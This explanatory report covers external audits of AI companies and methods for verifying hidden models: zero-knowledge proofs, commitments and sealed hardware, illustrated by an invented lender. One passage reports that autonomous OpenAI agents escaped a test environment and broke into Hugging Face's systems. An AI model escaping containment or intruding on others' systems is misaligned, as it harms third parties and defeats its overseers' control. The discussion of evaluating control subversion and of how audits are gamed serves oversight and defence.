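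OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of the promise.

Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing over what they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this claim a mischaracterisation. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). An auditor bound by stricter confidentiality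 terms could not have told the public about the disagreement.

A much smaller inquiry followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe its terms, which differ sharply from those of the longer assessments.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Inquiry into the Hugging Face breach |
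|---|---|---|---|
| People | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff | Six | Three |
| Time | Eleven weeks | Four months planned | Six days |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Whether models subvert attempts to control them | Seven questions agreed in advance |
| Main limit | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | The two sides disagree about the scope | The investigators could not query the main model involved |
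| Company's power to redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information | Any non-public information |

This was the only external investigation of the breach. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not run paired tests on it. They could examine the evidence on their seven questions but had no right to pursue further questions that arose from it. Under the same terms, investigators looking into the invented lender's refusal might be able to read the applicant's file but not rerun her application with another postcode.

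### Leaks, dependence and narrow scope

An auditor that works for several rivals becomes an attractive target for attackers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of publicly available models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

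Secret material is less likely to leak if it never leaves the operator's own equipment. Inspectors can also make an operator safer. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

Dependence on the operator is harder to fix. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke its access at will. METR acknowledges the ties and says that it shares a research centre with some AI developers' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

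METR's refusal of payment and its published disagreement with Anthropic are evidence that it does not simply approve what it sees, but they do not solve the problem that its access can be revoked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. A lender that invites an auditor in can later withdraw access, unless the auditor acts for an authority with legal powers.

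Another objection is that the public has to accept a judgement it can't examine. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence about AI risk should be public, because the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. This objection has less force against an audit of grounds, because whether a different postcode would have changed one refusal is a precise question, and a second auditor with the same access could repeat the calculation. Using two auditors who do not consult each other would make errors or favouritism much easier to detect, though it would not replace publication.

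An audit's scope is narrow partly because of its contract. An auditor can insist on the right to add questions as evidence emerges and to publish a list of those the operator declined to answer. If the invented lender refused to allow any test involving postcodes, readers of the list would learn something from the refusal itself.

### Whether the inspected code is the code in use

An auditor who has seen every file may still have examined the wrong version. The United Kingdom had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine the products it sold to British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the centre's staff held government security clearances. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British security official oversaw the work.

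The staff could read Huawei's source code, but network equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions that a build process generates from the source. An inspector therefore builds the source independently and compares the result with the file that the company shipped. If they match bit for bit, the shipped file came from the inspected code.

The oversight board's annual reports for 2018 and 2019 described serious difficulty with this step. Huawei kept poor track of the components in each version, and some of its build tools could produce different binaries from the same source, so a mismatch did not necessarily mean that anyone had substituted the code. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of using Huawei's equipment. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state.

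Part of the task is easier for the invented lender, because a trained model's weights are a fixed file. The auditor can compute a hash of the file during the inspection and compare it with the hash of any file the lender produces later. But the lender could show the auditor one file and use another to decide real applications.

The auditor could look for such a switch by collecting application details and decision notices directly from applicants, then running the applications through the inspected model. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases all matched, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the mismatch rate among similar applicants. However, a different program could make the same decisions for different reasons, so an auditor checking the reasons needs technical evidence of which program ran.

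## Checking a hidden model with cryptographic proofs or sealed hardware

An operator can supply this evidence without showing anyone the program. It can publish a value that commits it to one model and then prove statements about that model mathematically, or it can run the model in a sealed part of a computer that signs a record of what ran. Applicants can then check much of the evidence themselves rather than rely on an inspector's report.

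### Fixing the model in advance

A commitment is a published cryptographic value that fixes a hidden model or dataset so that nobody can swap it later. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write that a commitment must be binding, so that the operator cannot find a second model that matches the same value, and hiding, so that the value reveals nothing about the model.

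A plain hash is binding but does not always hide the hashed value. If the invented lender published a hash of its pass mark, a competitor could hash every number from 1 to 100 and see which result matched. The lender can prevent this by appending a long random number to the pass mark before hashing and keeping that number secret.

The lender could later open the commitment by handing over the points table and the random number, but then the table would no longer be secret. To keep it secret, the lender needs a way to prove things about the table without opening the commitment.

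### Proving something about hidden numbers

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator that holds hidden data convince someone that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else about it. The operator can always do this if the statement is true, but has only a negligible chance of convincing them if it is false.

Suppose the invented lender wants to prove to the refused applicant that her four answers lead to a refusal under its committed points table and pass mark. It first writes out the calculation as a grid of numbers linked by rules. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of rule.

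| Rule | What it checks in this refusal |
|---|---|
| Certain numbers must appear together in a table | Her postcode and 4 points are a matching pair in the committed points table, and the same holds for her other answers |
| Numbers in a row must satisfy an equation | 27 + 18 + 4 + 6 − 55 = 0 |
| Two numbers must be equal | The 55 in the sum is the 55 that the lender compares with the pass mark |

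The comparison with the pass mark is another lookup. The pass mark minus the applicant's score, 60 − 55 = 5, has to appear in a list of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The arithmetic wraps around to zero at a very large prime, so if the applicant had 65 points, the difference of −5 would become a huge number that is not on the list.

The lender then encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them. The applicant's software checks the rules at a random point instead of repeating the whole calculation. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a wrong number anywhere in the grid will almost certainly cause a mismatch. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false claim would pass one check less than once in 10³¹ attempts. Random padding in the polynomials keeps the checked values from revealing anything about the table.

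Most systems derive the random point from a hash of the commitments, so the lender cannot pick a convenient one. Anyone can also check the proof later without contacting the lender.

### From one commitment to every decision

Luck and colleagues explain the full sequence with an insurance company that wants to keep its claims model private. The invented lender could follow the same steps:

1. It publishes a commitment to its points table and pass mark.
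2. It proves to an auditor that the committed table has a required property, such as giving every postcode the same points. The auditor then approves the commitment.
3. With each decision, it sends the applicant a proof that the approved table turned her answers into that decision.

The lender's present table would fail the second step, because a typical postcode earns 12 points and hers earns 4.

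The third step addresses the problem of operators showing auditors one model and using another. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "deployment integrity gap". A proof attached to a customer's decision shows that the approved model produced it.

For this to work, all applicants need to see the same commitment, because a lender with two approved tables could choose between them according to who was applying. Both approvals and refusals need proofs. Otherwise, the lender could waive the pass mark for people from favoured districts, and every refusal would still come with a valid proof. The proofs don't cover changes a loan officer makes when reviewing borderline cases, so the lender would have to record those separately.

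### Accountable algorithms and false accusations

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll designed an early protocol of this kind for public authorities in his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Accountable Algorithms*. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) describes how it would work for a tax office that uses a secret income threshold to select returns for extra scrutiny.

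The office first publishes a commitment to its secret policy, *y*. A taxpayer sends in a return, *x*, and the office computes the result, *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*), where *f* is a public procedure. It tells the taxpayer the result and posts commitments to *x*, *y* and *z* in a public log, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed values satisfy the equation. The taxpayer can check that the commitments to *x* and *z* match the return and the result. Because the commitment to *y* must match the one published at the start, the taxpayer also knows that the office applied the same policy to everyone.

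The original analysis considered only how to catch a dishonest authority. Later analysis found that any taxpayer could falsely accuse an honest authority by claiming to have reported a different income. To judge that claim, outsiders needed reliable evidence of what the taxpayer had originally sent.

Künnemann and colleagues repaired the protocol in two ways. In one version, both sides sign their messages, and the taxpayer makes a separate commitment to the return, which the office stores in the log. In the other, the taxpayer's own commitment becomes part of the zero-knowledge proof. They verified that both versions correctly identify who cheated, using software that searches for attacks on security protocols. One check took about two hours and the other about half an hour.

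This fix would help the hypothetical lender as much as its applicants. If an applicant said she had entered an income of £40,000 but the lender had recorded £30,000, her signed commitment would show which figure she had entered.

The repaired protocol still has limits. Anyone, including a journalist, can act as judge, but Künnemann and colleagues' judging procedure sometimes needs an outside source to establish whether a result was correct. An authority can also stall the process by posting an invalid proof, which halts the taxpayer's part of it. The formal model omits Kroll's method for making random choices verifiable, which a lottery for school places would need.

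### ZkAudit, step by step

The protocol for the tax office assumes that someone wrote the policy. A learned model gets its policy from training data, so an auditor may also want proof of how the operator trained it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, covers both training and later audits:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to each training record.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the records, so that the operator cannot use the order to plant hidden behaviour.
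3. The operator trains the model in small batches. For each batch, it proves that it correctly computed the model's answers, the errors and the resulting changes to the weights.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor sends a function to run on the data and weights. The operator runs it and publishes the result with a proof.

The function in the last step can be any calculation. The researchers tried the method on a small film recommender and on models that classify photographs.

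| What the operator proves | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| How highly the recommender ranks a film, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Whether 1,020 training photographs resemble a copyright holder's work, or which demographic groups they show | $108 |
| That it trained a model honestly, with accuracy within 1% of normal | From $282 |
| How the recommender would behave if trained differently, which requires a second training run | $8,456 |

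The paper's headline costs of $10 for a recommender and $108 for an image classifier appear to cover only the audit step, not the proof of training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say a financial audit of a large US company costs $13 million on average, and even their most expensive audit cost less than 0.1% of that.

The operator does almost all of the computation. Proving one training step on a single photograph took up to 328 seconds, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The proof was about 9 kilobytes, so an applicant could check one like it on a phone.

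ZkAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the model's architecture, which is the number, type and arrangement of its layers. This could matter to a company that had spent years designing a neural network, though it would hardly matter to the invented lender, since everyone knows its points table has four inputs. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that some newer systems also hide the architecture, but that this usually makes proofs require more computation.

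ZkAudit also does not check whether the training data is genuine. If the lender had altered its records of past borrowers before committing to them, the proofs would still pass. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that a complete audit also needs evidence that the data is genuine and that the operator correctly converted it into the numbers the model uses.

### Proofs for a small credit model

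Scaramuzza and colleagues worked through a case much like the invented lender's. A financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit risk scores come from an approved neural network, without revealing the network. The institution gives the auditor the proof, a key for checking it, the commitment to the model, and a commitment to a list of approved inputs.

The researchers timed the proofs using a model with about 7,800 parameters (its learned numbers) for a public set of German credit data. On a desktop computer, each decision took 0.74 seconds to prove and 0.15 seconds to check. Proving a decision took about 110,000 times as long as making it without a proof, but a lender with a million applications a year could still prove every decision in under nine days on one such computer.

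A lender could save work by proving only a random sample of decisions. When one decision in 1,000 was proved, the average proving time per decision for a slightly simpler model fell to about 1.5 milliseconds. But a sample is little use to an applicant whose refusal is not in it, and a right to request a proof afterwards would serve her better. The lender would then have to commit to every applicant's data at the time of the decision, so that it could not change her data later.

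The proof covers a rounded version of the model, because proof systems like this one work with whole numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error at up to 0.1%, which could change the decision for someone very close to the pass mark. The lender can avoid this problem by using the rounded version for its real decisions. A large enough quantum computer would also make their proof method insecure. They accept this risk for an audit whose results matter for five to ten years, and recommend other methods for proofs that have to last longer.

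Some lenders already use such proofs. Allen and colleagues describe Qiro, a lending platform that runs credit-risk models on borrowers' data and posts proofs to a blockchain, so that investors can verify that the specified model produced the scores and approvals. The same technique could also serve applicants who are refused loans.

### Proofs for large language models

Proofs for large language models were slow until recently. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. Two systems described in November 2026 handle much larger models.

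*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system of the same name that proves that a committed language model produced a given text from a given prompt. On one graphics processor (GPU), the proof took 92.5 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, which are words or word fragments. A loan application with several letters would fit within that length. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents, and the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

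Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a secret model. The system therefore suits lenders that use an openly published model.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it has proved results from a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. It processes passages of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, averaging about nine seconds per passage on one GPU. By default, it proves only that the model would choose a particular next token after the passage. If that token were "refuse", the proof would cover the decision but not the reasoning written before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

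| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion active |
| What the proof covers | One run of the model | A whole reply | The next token, or every token by a looser standard |
| Proving time | 388 seconds | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | About 141 megabytes | About 19 megabytes |
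| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

Language models normally use arithmetic whose rounding can vary with the hardware, so running one twice may give slightly different results, but a proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct answer. Sable therefore converts the model to whole numbers. It also makes sure that no intermediate total is large enough to wrap around to zero, since a dishonest operator could exploit that to pass off a different calculation. After conversion, the 32-billion-parameter model's first choice of token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time on a standard collection of texts. A lender would have to make its decisions with the converted model, because a proof about that version doesn't apply to the original.

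Proving how an operator trained a large model is harder. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a modest amount of new data. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took between 122 and 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds on 512 tokens for models up to the same size, plus more than two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. Training repeats such calculations many times. Allen and colleagues conclude that methods for proving training still fall far short of what the most advanced models would require.

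*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that accepts less certainty in exchange for speed. The operator commits to every value in the calculation, and the person checking follows one path through the network to see whether the numbers along it are consistent. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. But the proof includes the weights on that path, so repeated checks expose more of the model. Allen and colleagues say methods of this type are good at catching an operator that has substituted a different model, but protection against one that invents intermediate values remains an open problem.

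### Questions that a proof can answer

An operator can prove the answer to any question that a program can answer from the committed model, the committed data and the auditor's own inputs, as long as this doesn't take too much computation. Many questions about the reasons for a decision are of this kind.

| Question about the invented lender | Can a proof answer it? |
|---|---|
| Would a typical postcode have changed this refusal? | Yes, by running the model twice and comparing the decisions |
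| Can a postcode ever change a decision? | For the points table, the lender can prove that it never does by showing that all 10,000 postcodes earn the same points. For a large neural network, a proof will usually cover only chosen applications |
| Does some step in the program amount to proxy use? | Yes, once people have agreed on the dataset and the thresholds |
| Did the training data contain a field for ethnicity? | Yes, if the lender committed to the data and its field names are accurate |
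| Is the applicant's recorded income correct? | No, although a proof could show that the figure came from the tax office |
| Why did staff add the postcode? | No |
| Does the law allow lenders to use postcodes? | No |

For the first question, the proof reveals only that the decision changes, so the applicant learns that her postcode made a difference while the points stay secret. The proof is stronger than an ordinary paired test because the lender cannot return answers from a more lenient model.

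As with a query interface, enough answers can reveal the model. An auditor who could ask whether a postcode earns more than 10 points, then more than 5 or 15, and so on, could find its exact points on a scale from 0 to 20 in at most five questions. About 50,000 questions would reveal the points for every postcode. The lender and the auditor therefore need to agree in advance which functions the auditor may run and how often.

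*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system for auditing individual predictions long after they are made. With each prediction, the customer gets a short cryptographic receipt linking it to the training data, the model and the customer's own information. The customer can later use the receipt to request an audit, which might change some of the customer's details to test for unfair treatment, or look for the training records that most affected the result.

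Arc uses secure multi-party computation instead of having the operator prove everything alone. Several organisations compute the answer together, each holding a share of the data that looks meaningless by itself, so none of them sees the whole. They use the receipt to check that nobody has swapped the model or data since the prediction. In the invented example, the organisations might be the lender, a regulator and a university. At least one of them has to be honest, and some versions need an honest majority. If one party sabotages the audit, the others can identify it, so the lender could not stop an awkward audit and blame a technical fault.

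Someone still has to decide what to check with these methods, so they do not replace inspection by a person who can read the code or search documents on the premises.

### When the operator knows the test cases

Some properties of a model, such as accuracy or equal treatment of groups, depend on which people the operator applies it to. The usual proof shows that the hidden model meets the standard for such a property on a particular set of test cases. Luck and colleagues found in July 2026 that this kind of proof can be seriously misleading.

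If an operator knows the test cases beforehand, it can produce a model that does well on those cases and badly on others of the same kind. In one demonstration, a model passed an audit requiring 99% accuracy but was right only about 30% of the time on new cases. The cryptographic proof correctly showed what the committed model did on the test set, but that result was not evidence of how the model would perform on other cases.

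Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six clearly had the weakness. The procedures for the other three were not described fully enough to be certain, but the proposals called for public test data, which would make them vulnerable. ZkAudit was not among the nine.

The remedy is to use fresh test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The operator commits to the model before the auditor draws the test cases. Luck and colleagues proved that a model that passes such a test also has the certified property in use, within a small margin of error, as long as the people it is used on resemble those in the test.

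The size of that margin depends on the number of test cases. A standard formula for the number needed is

*n* = ln(20) / (2*ε*²)

where *ε* is the margin. With 600 fresh cases, an auditor can be 95% confident that a model's true accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the measured accuracy. A margin of one point takes 14,979 cases. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used the same numbers for their ranking audits. The formula assumes that nobody fitted the model to the sample, and an operator that has seen the cases can break that assumption.

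The auditor also has to replace test cases that the operator has seen. For the hypothetical lender, applications that arrive after the commitment would be a good source, if the auditor selects them at random. Two of the three schemes that withstood the problem also keep checking the model during use.

Proofs about one decision don't have this weakness. When the lender proves that a different postcode would have reversed the applicant's refusal, the result only has to hold for her case. A proof that every postcode in the table earns the same points is also safe, because it covers all possible applications. The danger arises when an auditor runs paired tests on a known list of applicants and concludes that the model never uses postcodes.

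### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware encrypts the memory in this area and isolates the programs there from the rest of the machine. It can also produce an attestation, which is a record of the code and data that were loaded and run, signed with a key that never leaves the hardware.

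Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that uses such hardware to audit language models. It works in four stages:

1. **Load.** The sealed area starts up and creates an encryption key. The operator and the auditor check its attestation to make sure that it is running the agreed software. The operator then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and test cases.
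2. **Run.** The test program examines the model inside the sealed area. Neither party can see the other's material, and only a summary result comes out.
3. **Attest.** The hardware signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the test cases. The system publishes this statement in a public log.
4. **Serve.** The operator loads the model into a sealed area that answers users. The software there compares the model's hash with the audited one and stops if they differ. Each user receives an answer with an attestation that ties it to the user's question, the model and the audit result.

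In the hypothetical lender example, the applicant would receive a refusal with a signed statement that the audited model had produced it from her application. Like a zero-knowledge proof, this would link the audit to her decision. The auditor can also keep the test cases secret from the lender, which removes one way for the lender to prepare for them, provided it has not seen them elsewhere.

An attestation identifies a program by its hash, which is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what the program does. Schnabl and colleagues therefore require the basic software and its build instructions to be published, so that anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes. The weights and the auditor's test material stay confidential.

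The researchers tested the system on Amazon's cloud service with Llama-3.1, a model with eight billion parameters. The model was too large for the sealed area, so they compressed it to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| | Sealed area | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Compressed | Compressed | Uncompressed |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
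| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

According to the paper's summary, using the sealed area cost 2.2 times as much as using an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as using a GPU. The paper's detailed prices support the first figure, but the second matches the price ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. By those prices, the sealed area cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with their own sealed areas to reduce the extra cost to about five times, although in 2025 such an area could not span several GPUs.

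The system also allows an operator to audit a compressed model and then serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the full one. This may be acceptable for a general safety score, but it is weak evidence about the grounds for a particular refusal, because compression could easily change a borderline decision. A lender should use the same version for the audit and for its real decisions.

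The main drawback is that everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, which in this experiment was also the company that owned the computers. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to interfere with sealed areas or extract secrets from them. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a single flaw can expose the model and make the hardware's attestations unreliable. An operator could run the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people could choose which attestation to believe. But the model would then be in more places, and a leak from any of them would reveal it.

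### Choosing a method

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden | The weights and, if required, the inputs. Often not the architecture, and the operator usually sees the test cases | The weights, the users' questions and the auditor's test cases |
| Who must be trusted | No company, if the cryptography is sound. Some methods need a one-time setup with at least one honest participant | The maker of the hardware |
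| Cost | For a small credit model, about 110,000 times the ordinary calculation, but still under a second | In the 2025 test, 2.2 times an ordinary processor and about 48 times a GPU |
| Model size | Up to 400.7 billion parameters with FlashProve | Eight billion parameters, compressed, in the 2025 test |
| Later checks | Anyone can check the proof on its own | Anyone can check the signature, but it loses its value if someone breaks the hardware |

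For a points table or a small neural network, zero-knowledge proofs are the better choice. They take little enough computation to use for every decision, and the applicant doesn't have to trust a hardware company. Sealed hardware is more attractive when a system combines several programs, because it can run ordinary software without anyone rewriting each calculation for a proof.

A lender could also use both methods. The invented lender, for example, might run the language model that reads the applicant's letters in sealed hardware and prove the points calculation cryptographically. The hardware would have to sign a commitment to the corrected debts figure, and the proof would have to use that figure. Otherwise, the lender could change the figure between the two steps and still produce valid evidence for each.
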